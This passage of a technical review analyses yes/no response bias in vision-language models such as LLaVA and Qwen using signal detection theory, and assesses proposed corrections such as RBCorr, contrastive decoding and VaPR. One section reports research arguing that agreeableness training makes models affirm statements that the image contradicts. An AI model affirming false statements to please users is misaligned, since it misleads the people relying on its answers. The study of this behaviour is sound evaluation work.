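The comparison is less decisive because the transfers differ in size. System tokens usually hold most of the attention, so taking attention from them moves much more of it than taking it from the text. The 58.0% is also hardly better than the 57.8% from answering "No" every time.

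Removing attention from the system tokens without giving it to anything else had almost no effect, leaving the True-rate on Winoground at 94.8%. Removal and redistribution both keep the same ratio of image to text attention, but only redistribution strengthens the signals from the image and the question. This supports the idea that these signals are too weak in these layers.

### Coarse impressions

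Chan and colleagues attribute the model's reliance on coarse impressions to its attention to the system tokens. Such impressions are often enough to answer MME questions but not to tell similar captions apart.

They checked this on POPE. After the change, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.1% on the adversarial version, where absent objects fit the scene. It fell from 90.4% to 88.7% on the random version and stayed almost the same on the popular one. This matches their prediction, but so does a general drop in readiness to say "Yes":

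| POPE version | Positive accuracy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.1% → 80.7% | 9.3% → 3.3% |
| Popular | 90.1% → 80.7% | 14.1% → 5.1% |
| Adversarial | 90.1% → 80.6% | 25.7% → 10.4% |

The model scored about 9 points lower on present objects in every version. Accuracy improved only on the adversarial version because the model had the most false alarms to correct there.

The internal representations of image and text also became less similar after the change, as the researchers had predicted. For Winoground, the average similarity fell from 0.137 to 0.090, but it fell just as much for MME, where accuracy got worse. Image and text tokens both draw on the same system tokens, so cutting off that shared source could make them less similar even if the model gained no finer detail.

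NaturalBench's A/B questions also count against this explanation. They use the same collection of adversarial photographs, so better access to detail should improve those answers too. But paired accuracy rose only from 39.5% to 41.5% on the A/B questions, compared with 21.6% to 34.6% on the yes/no questions. In another test, the researchers asked whether a picture of a pizza topped with strawberries showed a normal scene. The change turned the model's "Yes" into "No", but the model described the topping as unusual both times. These results suggest that the change affects which answer the model chooses more than what it perceives.

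### Does the attention result hold for other models?

The effect was clear in only some models of one family. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the same change lowered the True-rate on Winoground from 91% to 77%. But accuracy on MME fell from 75.7% to 40.6%, so the model either became systematically wrong or gave many invalid replies.

In LLaVA-1.5 13B, the True-rate rose on three of five tests, including Winoground, where it went from 74% to 79%. Moving system attention only to the image or only to the text still improved accuracy on both tests for which the paper reports it. In Qwen2-VL 7B, accuracy changed by less than half a point on every test. The researchers suggest that Qwen may already distribute its attention more efficiently because its image and language parts were trained together.

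Attention to system tokens therefore seems to contribute to the lean in the smaller LLaVA models, but there is little evidence that it's a general cause. Even in those models, the experiment shows how to change the answers but doesn't explain why the model learned to fall back on "Yes". Chan and colleagues call the reliance on coarse impressions a learned default, so the training data could be the original cause.

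### Training to be agreeable

Developers often train models to give answers that people like, for example through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people rate highly. If people prefer agreement, models may learn to agree. Thube (2025) argues in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* that such training makes models affirm statements that the image contradicts.

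The evidence comes from an audit called MATS. One part uses plainly false statements, such as "The couch is above the teddy bear". Another checks whether a model changes its answer when a statement's "left" becomes "right", or "above" becomes "below". The audit compares two models that generate text with CLIP and a similar encoder, SigLIP:

| Model | Agreed with false statements | Changed its answer | 95% interval for changed answers |
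|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 78% | 1.2% | 0.2–6.4% |
| Qwen-VL-chat | 75% | 3.1% | 0.9–9.9% |
| CLIP | 12% | 57.1% | 44.1–69.4% |
| SigLIP | 8% | 68.2% | 55.6–78.9% |

Thube infers that the difference comes from instruction tuning, which the encoders did not have. But the two groups did different tasks. LLaVA and Qwen judged one statement at a time and could answer "TRUE" to everything. For the encoders, the audit compared the scores of two texts and counted the higher-scoring one as the model's choice, so they could not accept both.

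Changing the task can produce a large gap even when the model stays the same. On VELOCITI, LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored almost twice as high when it only had to rank the true caption above the false one as when it had to judge both correctly. A fair version of MATS would either have LLaVA and Qwen choose between two statements, as the encoders do, or set a threshold for the encoders so that they judge one statement at a time.

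The samples are also small, at roughly 55 to 85 items per model, judging by the widths of the intervals. CLIP's interval includes 50%, the rate at which random answers would change, so this part of the audit doesn't show that CLIP understands "left" and "right". The near-constant answers of LLaVA and Qwen are very unlikely to be due to chance, though, and their high agreement with false statements suggests that the repeated answer was usually "TRUE".

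Thube also copied internal activity from runs where LLaVA rejected a false statement into runs where it accepted one. This corrected the answer in about 23% of cases, which shows that some parts of the model influence the error, but not that training the model to be agreeable caused it. These parts also don't clearly match those in the attention experiment. In Thube's audit, copying worked best at layers 7 and 8, whereas Chan and colleagues found that changing attention in the first half of the 32 layers only did harm.

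An explanation based on RLHF does not fit LLaVA-1.5 well, because *VaPR* describes its standard version as a product of supervised tuning, in which a model imitates example answers instead of learning from ratings. The model could still have learned to agree from those examples. *VaPR* also gave LLaVA and Qwen models preference training, using pairs of correct and subtly wrong answers, and this shifted them towards "No" on NaturalBench. Some, most of all LLaVA-1.5 13B, came to say "No" more often than "Yes". The effect of preference training thus depends on which answers it rewards.

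Text models don't consistently lean towards agreement either. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five chat models questions about legal texts in several forms. A neutral question might ask whether a clause is "valid" or "void", while another version asks whether the model agrees that it is valid. In English, all five chose the first option less often when asked whether they agreed with it. GPT-4o, for instance, chose it 2,129 times in the neutral form but said "Yes" only 1,417 times in the agreement form. In German, GPT-4o and two other models chose it more often when asked whether they agreed.

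The English results suggest that the models are reluctant to endorse the first option, whereas Braun concludes that they favour the word "No". Braun's reason is that most of them also said "No" often when asked whether they disagreed. But answering "No" to that question endorses the first option, so GPT-4o should have said it about 2,129 times, and it did so 1,476 times. The other four models also said "No" too rarely by this standard. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, the direction of the bias also differed between chat models from the same company.

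### Fine details and leans towards "False"

The idea of coarse impressions most directly predicts that LLaVA-1.5 7B leans strongly towards "True" on Winoground but hardly at all on POPE's random items.

A habit learned from training data can also matter more when details are hard to see. Suppose a model has learned to expect that a share p of all statements is true, and combines this with the evidence in the best possible way. In the signal detection model from earlier, its criterion is then

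c = −ln[p / (1 − p)] / d′

If a model expects 75% of statements to be true, its response criterion c is −0.4 when its sensitivity d′ is 2.6 and −1.3 when d′ is 0.84. A more negative c means a stronger lean towards "True", so the same expectation has more influence when the evidence is weak.

If p is fixed, the formula also implies that c × d′ should be the same on every set of items. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the product is +0.05 on POPE's random items, −1.5 on Winoground and +0.5 on MME. These correspond to an expected share of true statements of about 49%, 82% and 39%. No single value of p fits all three, even allowing for some error in the normal curves.

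The training-data explanation is compatible with this if models learn a different expectation for each kind of question. Training examples that ask whether a caption fits may nearly always have the answer "yes", while questions about single objects may have a more even mix. This could also explain why LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B accepted almost every "later/finally" statement in TempVS but showed no lean towards "True" on three-event "before/after" statements. Nobody has yet tested this by counting the answers for each wording in these models' training data.

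Only the training-data explanation has direct experimental support as a cause of leans towards "False". The evidence comes from the model that Liu and colleagues trained on negative examples alone and from the Vicuna version of InstructBLIP. Training a model to be agreeable should make it lean towards "True", unless the training happens to reward rejection. The attention hypothesis depends on the fallback answer being "Yes", so it doesn't explain why LLaVA-1.5 7B originally leaned towards "No" on MME.

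## Can the bias be corrected without creating the opposite one?

An evaluator can correct the bias on a single set of questions by using about a hundred labelled examples to shift the model's threshold until it answers "True" about as often as it should. The same correction is unreliable elsewhere because the size of the bias, and sometimes its direction, changes with the questions, the prompt and the model.

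A correction can move the threshold between "True" and "False", or it can make the model better at telling true statements from false ones. The table shows what each change would do to the invented model A from earlier:

| Model A | d′ | c | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | Accuracy | True-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.76 | −0.90 | 90% | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Neutral threshold | 0.76 | 0 | 65% | 65% | 65% | 50% |
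| Threshold moved too far | 0.76 | +0.90 | 30% | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Sensitivity doubled | 1.52 | −0.90 | 95% | 44% | 70% | 75% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Doubling the sensitivity reduces both kinds but leaves most of the bias.

Many papers report only accuracy and the True-rate. On a balanced test, that is enough to work out what happened to each kind of statement:

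change in positive accuracy = change in accuracy + change in True-rate

change in negative accuracy = change in accuracy − change in True-rate

On a test set with equal numbers of true and false statements, if accuracy rises by 3 points while the True-rate falls by 10, the model has become 13 points more accurate on false statements and 7 points less accurate on true ones. A method that improves accuracy on both has done more than shift the model's threshold for answering True.

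### A separate threshold for each pair

*NaturalBench* tests how well models would score if they had to answer "Yes" and "No" equally often. Normally, a model answers "Yes" when its probability for "Yes" minus its probability for "No" is above zero. The designers replaced zero with a threshold τ, adjusted for each item so that the model gave different answers for the two photographs. For group accuracy, they adjusted τ so that the model answered "Yes" to two of the four combinations of photograph and question and "No" to the other two.

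| | Question accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 38.6% → 86.2% | 14.4% → 49.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 94.0% | 40.5% → 75.6% |
| Guessing | 25% → 50% | 6% → 17% |

The last row follows from the rules of the test, which also make guessing easier. Most of the improvement is still real, and it shows the models often had the right information but repeated an answer anyway.

A fixed threshold could not recover this much, because comparing two photographs is easier than judging one. In the signal detection model, with independent evidence for each photograph, a model picks the right one with probability Φ(d′/√2), so a score of 86.2% corresponds to a d′ of 1.54. With a neutral fixed threshold, the same model would get 78% of single answers right, and both answers right in about 61% of pairs. On this rough estimate, a little under half of LLaVA's gain comes from removing the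 bias, and the rest comes from comparing the photographs.

The method requires answer probabilities and the information that "Yes" is correct for exactly one photograph in each pair. Its designers acknowledge that this departs from the original task of answering about one photograph at a time. Someone who sends a model a single picture can't provide that information, so the method can help diagnose the bias but isn't a usable way to correct it.

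### Subtracting the average answer

RBCorr, the method of Bhatt and Ivanova, works on single questions. It has four steps:

1. For each question, record the model's log-probabilities for "Yes" and "No", adding together the versions with and without a leading space.
2. Draw a small calibration set with equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" questions.
3. Average the log-probability of each answer over that set.
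4. Subtract these averages from the log-probabilities of every other question, and choose the answer with the higher result.

This is equivalent to answering "Yes" whenever the log-odds of "Yes" exceed their average on the calibration set. The set is balanced, so that average is midway between the averages for positive and negative questions, where c is zero.

The calibration questions need to be balanced between "Yes" and "No" answers. Suppose a model has a d′ of 2, and 80% of the calibration questions have the answer "Yes". A threshold set at the average score would then be too high, at a c of +0.6. The corrected model would lean towards "No", getting 95% of negative questions right but only 66% of positive ones, compared with 84% of each at a neutral threshold.

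Bhatt and Ivanova tried calibration sets of 20 to 1,000 questions and found that about 100 were generally enough. On reading comprehension questions, the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 59.0% to 87.9%, and the share of questions it answered "True" went from 41 percentage points away from 50% to 1 point away. The instruction-trained version, which had a much weaker bias, gained only 2.1 points in accuracy. On questions about the properties of things, the instruction-trained version's accuracy stayed at 86.3% while its small bias shrank further.

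Two older methods also improved the base model's reading comprehension answers, but by less than RBCorr, which added 28.9 points. Contextual Calibration, which estimates the bias from an empty question such as "N/A", added 11.8 points. Batch Calibration, which uses the average over a batch of test questions, added 26.5. It needs no labels, but if most statements in the batch are true, it will cause the same error as an unbalanced calibration set.

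The corrections rarely worked outside the setting they came from. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. This happened in 22% of transfers between datasets, and in 10% of transfers between models or between prompts. On average, a correction taken from another model in the same family made the bias about 3 points worse.

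All of these tests used questions without images. The procedure would work the same way with images, but the transfer problem would probably remain. LLaVA-1.5 7B leans strongly towards "Yes" on Winoground and towards "No" on MME, so no single constant can correct both biases.

### Contrastive decoding

Some methods change how a model arrives at its answer and need no labelled examples. Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) runs the model twice, once with the real image and once with a noisy copy. The idea is that the noisy copy will bring out answers based on habits of language, which the method can then subtract. If L is the log-odds of "Yes" with the real image and L′ the log-odds with the noisy one, the new log-odds are

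(1 + α)L − αL′

α sets the strength of the contrast. The model now answers "Yes" whenever L is above αL′/(1 + α). If "No" is the more likely answer for the noisy image, L′ is negative and the threshold for "Yes" drops below zero. With α = 1 and L′ = −2, for example, the threshold is −1.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that this usually happens. On POPE's random questions about MSCOCO photographs, LLaVA-1.5 7B answered "Yes" 39.2% of the time with the real images and 28.2% with the noisy ones. Its accuracy with the noisy images was 76.7%, which implies that it answered "Yes" for only 1.5% of absent objects, compared with 2.1% with the real images. The noise made the model miss more of the objects that were present, but it didn't add the false alarms that VCD is meant to subtract.

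Yin and colleagues then built two controls that only push answers towards "Yes". One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. Here is how these controls compare with VCD on two versions of POPE, the second of which uses photographs from a collection called GQA. The last two columns follow from the first two:

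| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Accuracy | True-rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO random, unmodified | 87.1% | 39.2% | 2.75 | +0.66 |
| VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 2.46 | +0.19 |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6% | 40.2% | 2.71 | +0.59 |
| "Yes" for close calls | 89.6% | 44.2% | 2.67 | +0.35 |
| GQA adversarial, unmodified | 80.9% | 53.9% | 1.77 | −0.14 |
| VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 1.74 | −0.49 |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 80.5% | 55.9% | 1.76 | −0.22 |
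| "Yes" for close calls | 76.4% | 65.9% | 1.69 | −0.58 |

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) pushes answers toward "Yes", which is the wrong direction for a model with a yes-bias. It raised accuracy where the model had said "Yes" too rarely and lowered it where the model already said "Yes" too often. It didn't raise d′, which measures how well the model tells true statements from false ones, in either case. On the test where the model had said "Yes" too rarely, changing close calls to "Yes" raised accuracy more than VCD did, even though that isn't a cure for hallucination.

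A second control concerns how the model picks its answer. Many papers sample the model's answer, so one with a probability of 8.8% comes up 8.8% of the time. VCD also discards any answer whose probability is below a set fraction of the top answer's. With only two possible answers, this often leaves just one, which removes random mistakes caused by sampling.

Yin and colleagues say that the rule alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement, which is true on some tests. On GQA's adversarial questions, the rule raised LLaVA-1.5 7B from 75.1% to 76.3%, and full VCD reached 76.4%. On MSCOCO's random questions, however, the rule accounted for 1.8 points of VCD's 4.2-point gain. The rest came with a rise in the True-rate from 39.8% to 46.4%, while d′ stayed at about 2.4, so the shift towards "Yes" explains that part of the gain.

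Without sampling, VCD also lowered LLaVA's score on MME's perception tasks from 1,475 to 1,390 and raised the share of image descriptions with an invented object from 21.6% to 25.4%. If the method suppressed hallucinations, the descriptions should have improved.

A follow-up, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026), supports the critique. It reports that the contrast carries no information, at any layer of the network, about whether a question will lead to a hallucination. Adding a single constant reproduced the contrast's effect on the threshold, and an unstructured perturbation matched it.

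No direct rebuttal of the critique seems to have appeared, but researchers still propose new variants. *Mask What Matters* (2026) presents one and repeats the original rationale that contrast weakens words that come from language habits. The critique doesn't rule out that some other contrast could help, but a new variant would have to outperform a constant shift of the same size to show that it does.

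### Answering from an earlier layer

Energy-guided decoding, the method that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, usually moves answers towards "No". A language model processes its input in layers and normally answers from the last one. This method converts the internal state at every layer into scores for each possible next token, and calculates an energy for each layer:

energy = −log(sum of exp(score) over all tokens)

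The model then answers from the layer with the lowest energy. This requires access to the model's internals, but no labelled examples or second run.

The paper's main results list accuracy, F1 and the distance of the True-rate from 50%. The True-rates, d′ and c below follow from those figures for LLaVA-1.5:

| POPE version | Accuracy | True-rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA adversarial | 69.4% → 79.6% | 77% → 58% | 1.57 → 1.73 | −0.97 → −0.30 |
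| A-OKVQA adversarial | 69.1% → 77.4% | 76% → 59% | 1.46 → 1.57 | −0.90 → −0.29 |
| MSCOCO adversarial | 79.1% → 82.9% | 60% → 45% | 1.72 → 1.94 | −0.36 → +0.19 |
| MSCOCO popular | 86.0% → 85.8% | 53% → 42% | 2.18 → 2.29 | −0.14 → +0.36 |

Most of the effect is a shift in the threshold for answering "Yes". The shift removed much of the lean towards "Yes" where it was strong, and accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points, but it overshot where the lean was weak. On MSCOCO's popular questions, the model went from leaning slightly towards "Yes" to leaning more strongly towards "No", with no gain in accuracy.

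The small rise in d′ in every row suggests that the earlier layer may also separate present from absent objects slightly better. Fewer free descriptions contained an invented object (12.2%, down from 17.8%), but a larger share of all the objects mentioned were invented (9.4%, up from 5.4%). Liu and colleagues note that the method mostly selects the second-last layer, so always answering from that layer would be an easy control.

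A correction that reduces yes-bias in one set-up could create a no-bias in another, because the same model can start from a different True-rate. On GQA's adversarial questions, Liu and colleagues measured a True-rate of 77% for unmodified LLaVA-1.5, while Yin and colleagues measured 54%, although both always took the model's most probable answer. If the method lowered the True-rate by the same 18 points in Yin and colleagues' set-up, the result would be about 35%, a clear lean towards "No".

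### A lean that comes from the scoring

The way an evaluator reads the answers can produce gaps of this size. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* recorded LLaVA-1.5 7B's first token on 9,000 questions, and it was always "Yes" or "No" with a capital letter and a leading space. An evaluator who compares the probabilities of lowercase "yes" and "no" without the space is therefore comparing tokens the model never produced.

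On the adversarial questions, this reading turned 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers into "yes". The True-rate rose from 45% to 76% and c fell from +0.19 to −0.95, although the model's answers had not changed. A correction that moved answers towards "No" would look very successful under this reading but do harm under the first. It is unclear which reading the six published papers in the survey used, but five report smaller F1 gains on these questions than the 6.1 points that the change of reading alone accounts for.

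With the correct reading, the paper tested nine corrections of its own, and none beat the unmodified model. Six were meant to tie answers more closely to the image. The model had paid more attention to the image when it was wrong than when it was right, but such corrections are based on the opposite assumption.

### Training on closely matched answers

Unlike a constant correction, training can change what a model can tell apart. In the previous section's experiment with training mixtures, equal numbers of positive and negative instructions gave a d′ of about 2.4, compared with 0.2 for positive instructions alone, though the test items came from the same source as the training examples.

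*VaPR* instead uses pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong. It takes 30,000 correct answers from LLaVA's training data and uses GPT-4o to change the key detail in each, for example turning "There are four planes visible in the image" into "There are six planes visible in the image". The wrong answers are similar to the correct ones in length and style, which keeps a model from learning to prefer, for instance, the shorter answer. Among the yes/no questions, half of the correct answers are "Yes" and half are "No". The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the correct answer more probable relative to the wrong one than it was in the original model.

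The developers attribute the models' shift towards "No" on NaturalBench to better perception and reasoning. Better perception should bring the True-rate closer to 50%, but it doesn't explain why LLaVA-1.5 13B and some others ended up answering "No" more often than "Yes".

*VaPR* does not report accuracy separately for true and false statements, but LLaVA-1.5 13B most likely became better at rejecting false statements and worse at accepting true ones. Accuracy on true statements can rise only if overall accuracy rises by more than the True-rate falls. The model's group accuracy rose from 14.9% to 18.2%, which suggests a modest gain in overall accuracy. Its True-rate fell from above 50% to below it, probably by more than that gain.

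The other results suggest a small real improvement. LLaVA-1.5 13B also gained 2.1 points on CV-Bench, a test of counting and spatial reasoning. On POPE, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.5 points for LLaVA-1.5 7B to a gain of 1.8 for Qwen2-VL 2B. Ordinary training on the correct answers alone lowered the scores of all six models on both POPE and NaturalBench, so the improvement seems to come from the wrong answers in the pairs.

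### Video methods and one-sided tests

*VADER* (Xing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines two of the approaches above for video. It moves attention from system tokens to the video in five layers, chosen separately for each question. It also runs the model a second time with the most important parts of every frame hidden, and subtracts the result, as in contrastive decoding. In image models, shifting attention away from system tokens mostly made "Yes" answers rarer, while contrastive decoding made them more common. It is therefore hard to predict whether the combination will make "Yes" answers rarer or more common, and the paper reports no True-rates.

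On EventHallusion, a test of yes/no questions about events, VADER raised LLaVA-Video-7B's accuracy from 63.6% to 72.6%. Xing and colleagues chose their settings with this model on this test, so the figure is somewhat inflated. When VADER did the hiding at other layers, accuracy was between 68.1% and 72.0%, still well above 63.6%. With the settings chosen for LLaVA-Video-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 71.0%.

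Scores on VideoHallucer are harder to interpret. Its official score is paired accuracy, so a model that always answers "No" scores zero. If only the misleading questions count, the same model scores 100%. Model A's negative accuracy would rise from 30% to 90% under the overcorrected threshold in the first table, with no gain in overall accuracy.

*VADER* doesn't specify which scoring it uses. It reports that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 77.9% before the correction and 81.8% after. The 77.9% is far above the 53.3% that GPT-4o scored on pairs in 2024, but close to the 75.8% that Liu and colleagues' 2026 paper on anchor frames reports for Qwen3-VL-8B on misleading questions alone. *VADER* may therefore also have scored only misleading questions, in which case the gain could mean only that the model says "No" more often.

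Liu and colleagues' method increases attention to the frames that a model neglects. They state that they score LLaVA-based models on pairs of basic and misleading questions, but Qwen models only on the misleading ones. The method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on those questions from 75.8% to 79.5%. Without its score on the basic questions, we can't rule out that the gain came from a shift towards answering "No".

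The result for Video-LLaVA is more informative, because its paired accuracy rose from 16.9% to 31.8%. But the model started with an extreme bias towards "Yes". With its d′ of 0.82 on the 2024 leaderboard, a neutral threshold alone could raise its paired accuracy to about 43%, so even this gain doesn't require better perception. On EventHallusion, the same correction raised the model's score on the "misleading" questions from 41% to 77% but lowered it on the "mix" questions from 58% to 47%.

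With VADER, LLaVA-Video-7B gained 1.4 points on MVBench and 1.7 on TVBench. These tests are multiple-choice, so a changed preference for "Yes" or "No" can't explain the gains, which suggests that the model gets slightly more from the video. On the yes/no questions of another test, VidHalluc, its accuracy fell from 75.0% to 71.5%.
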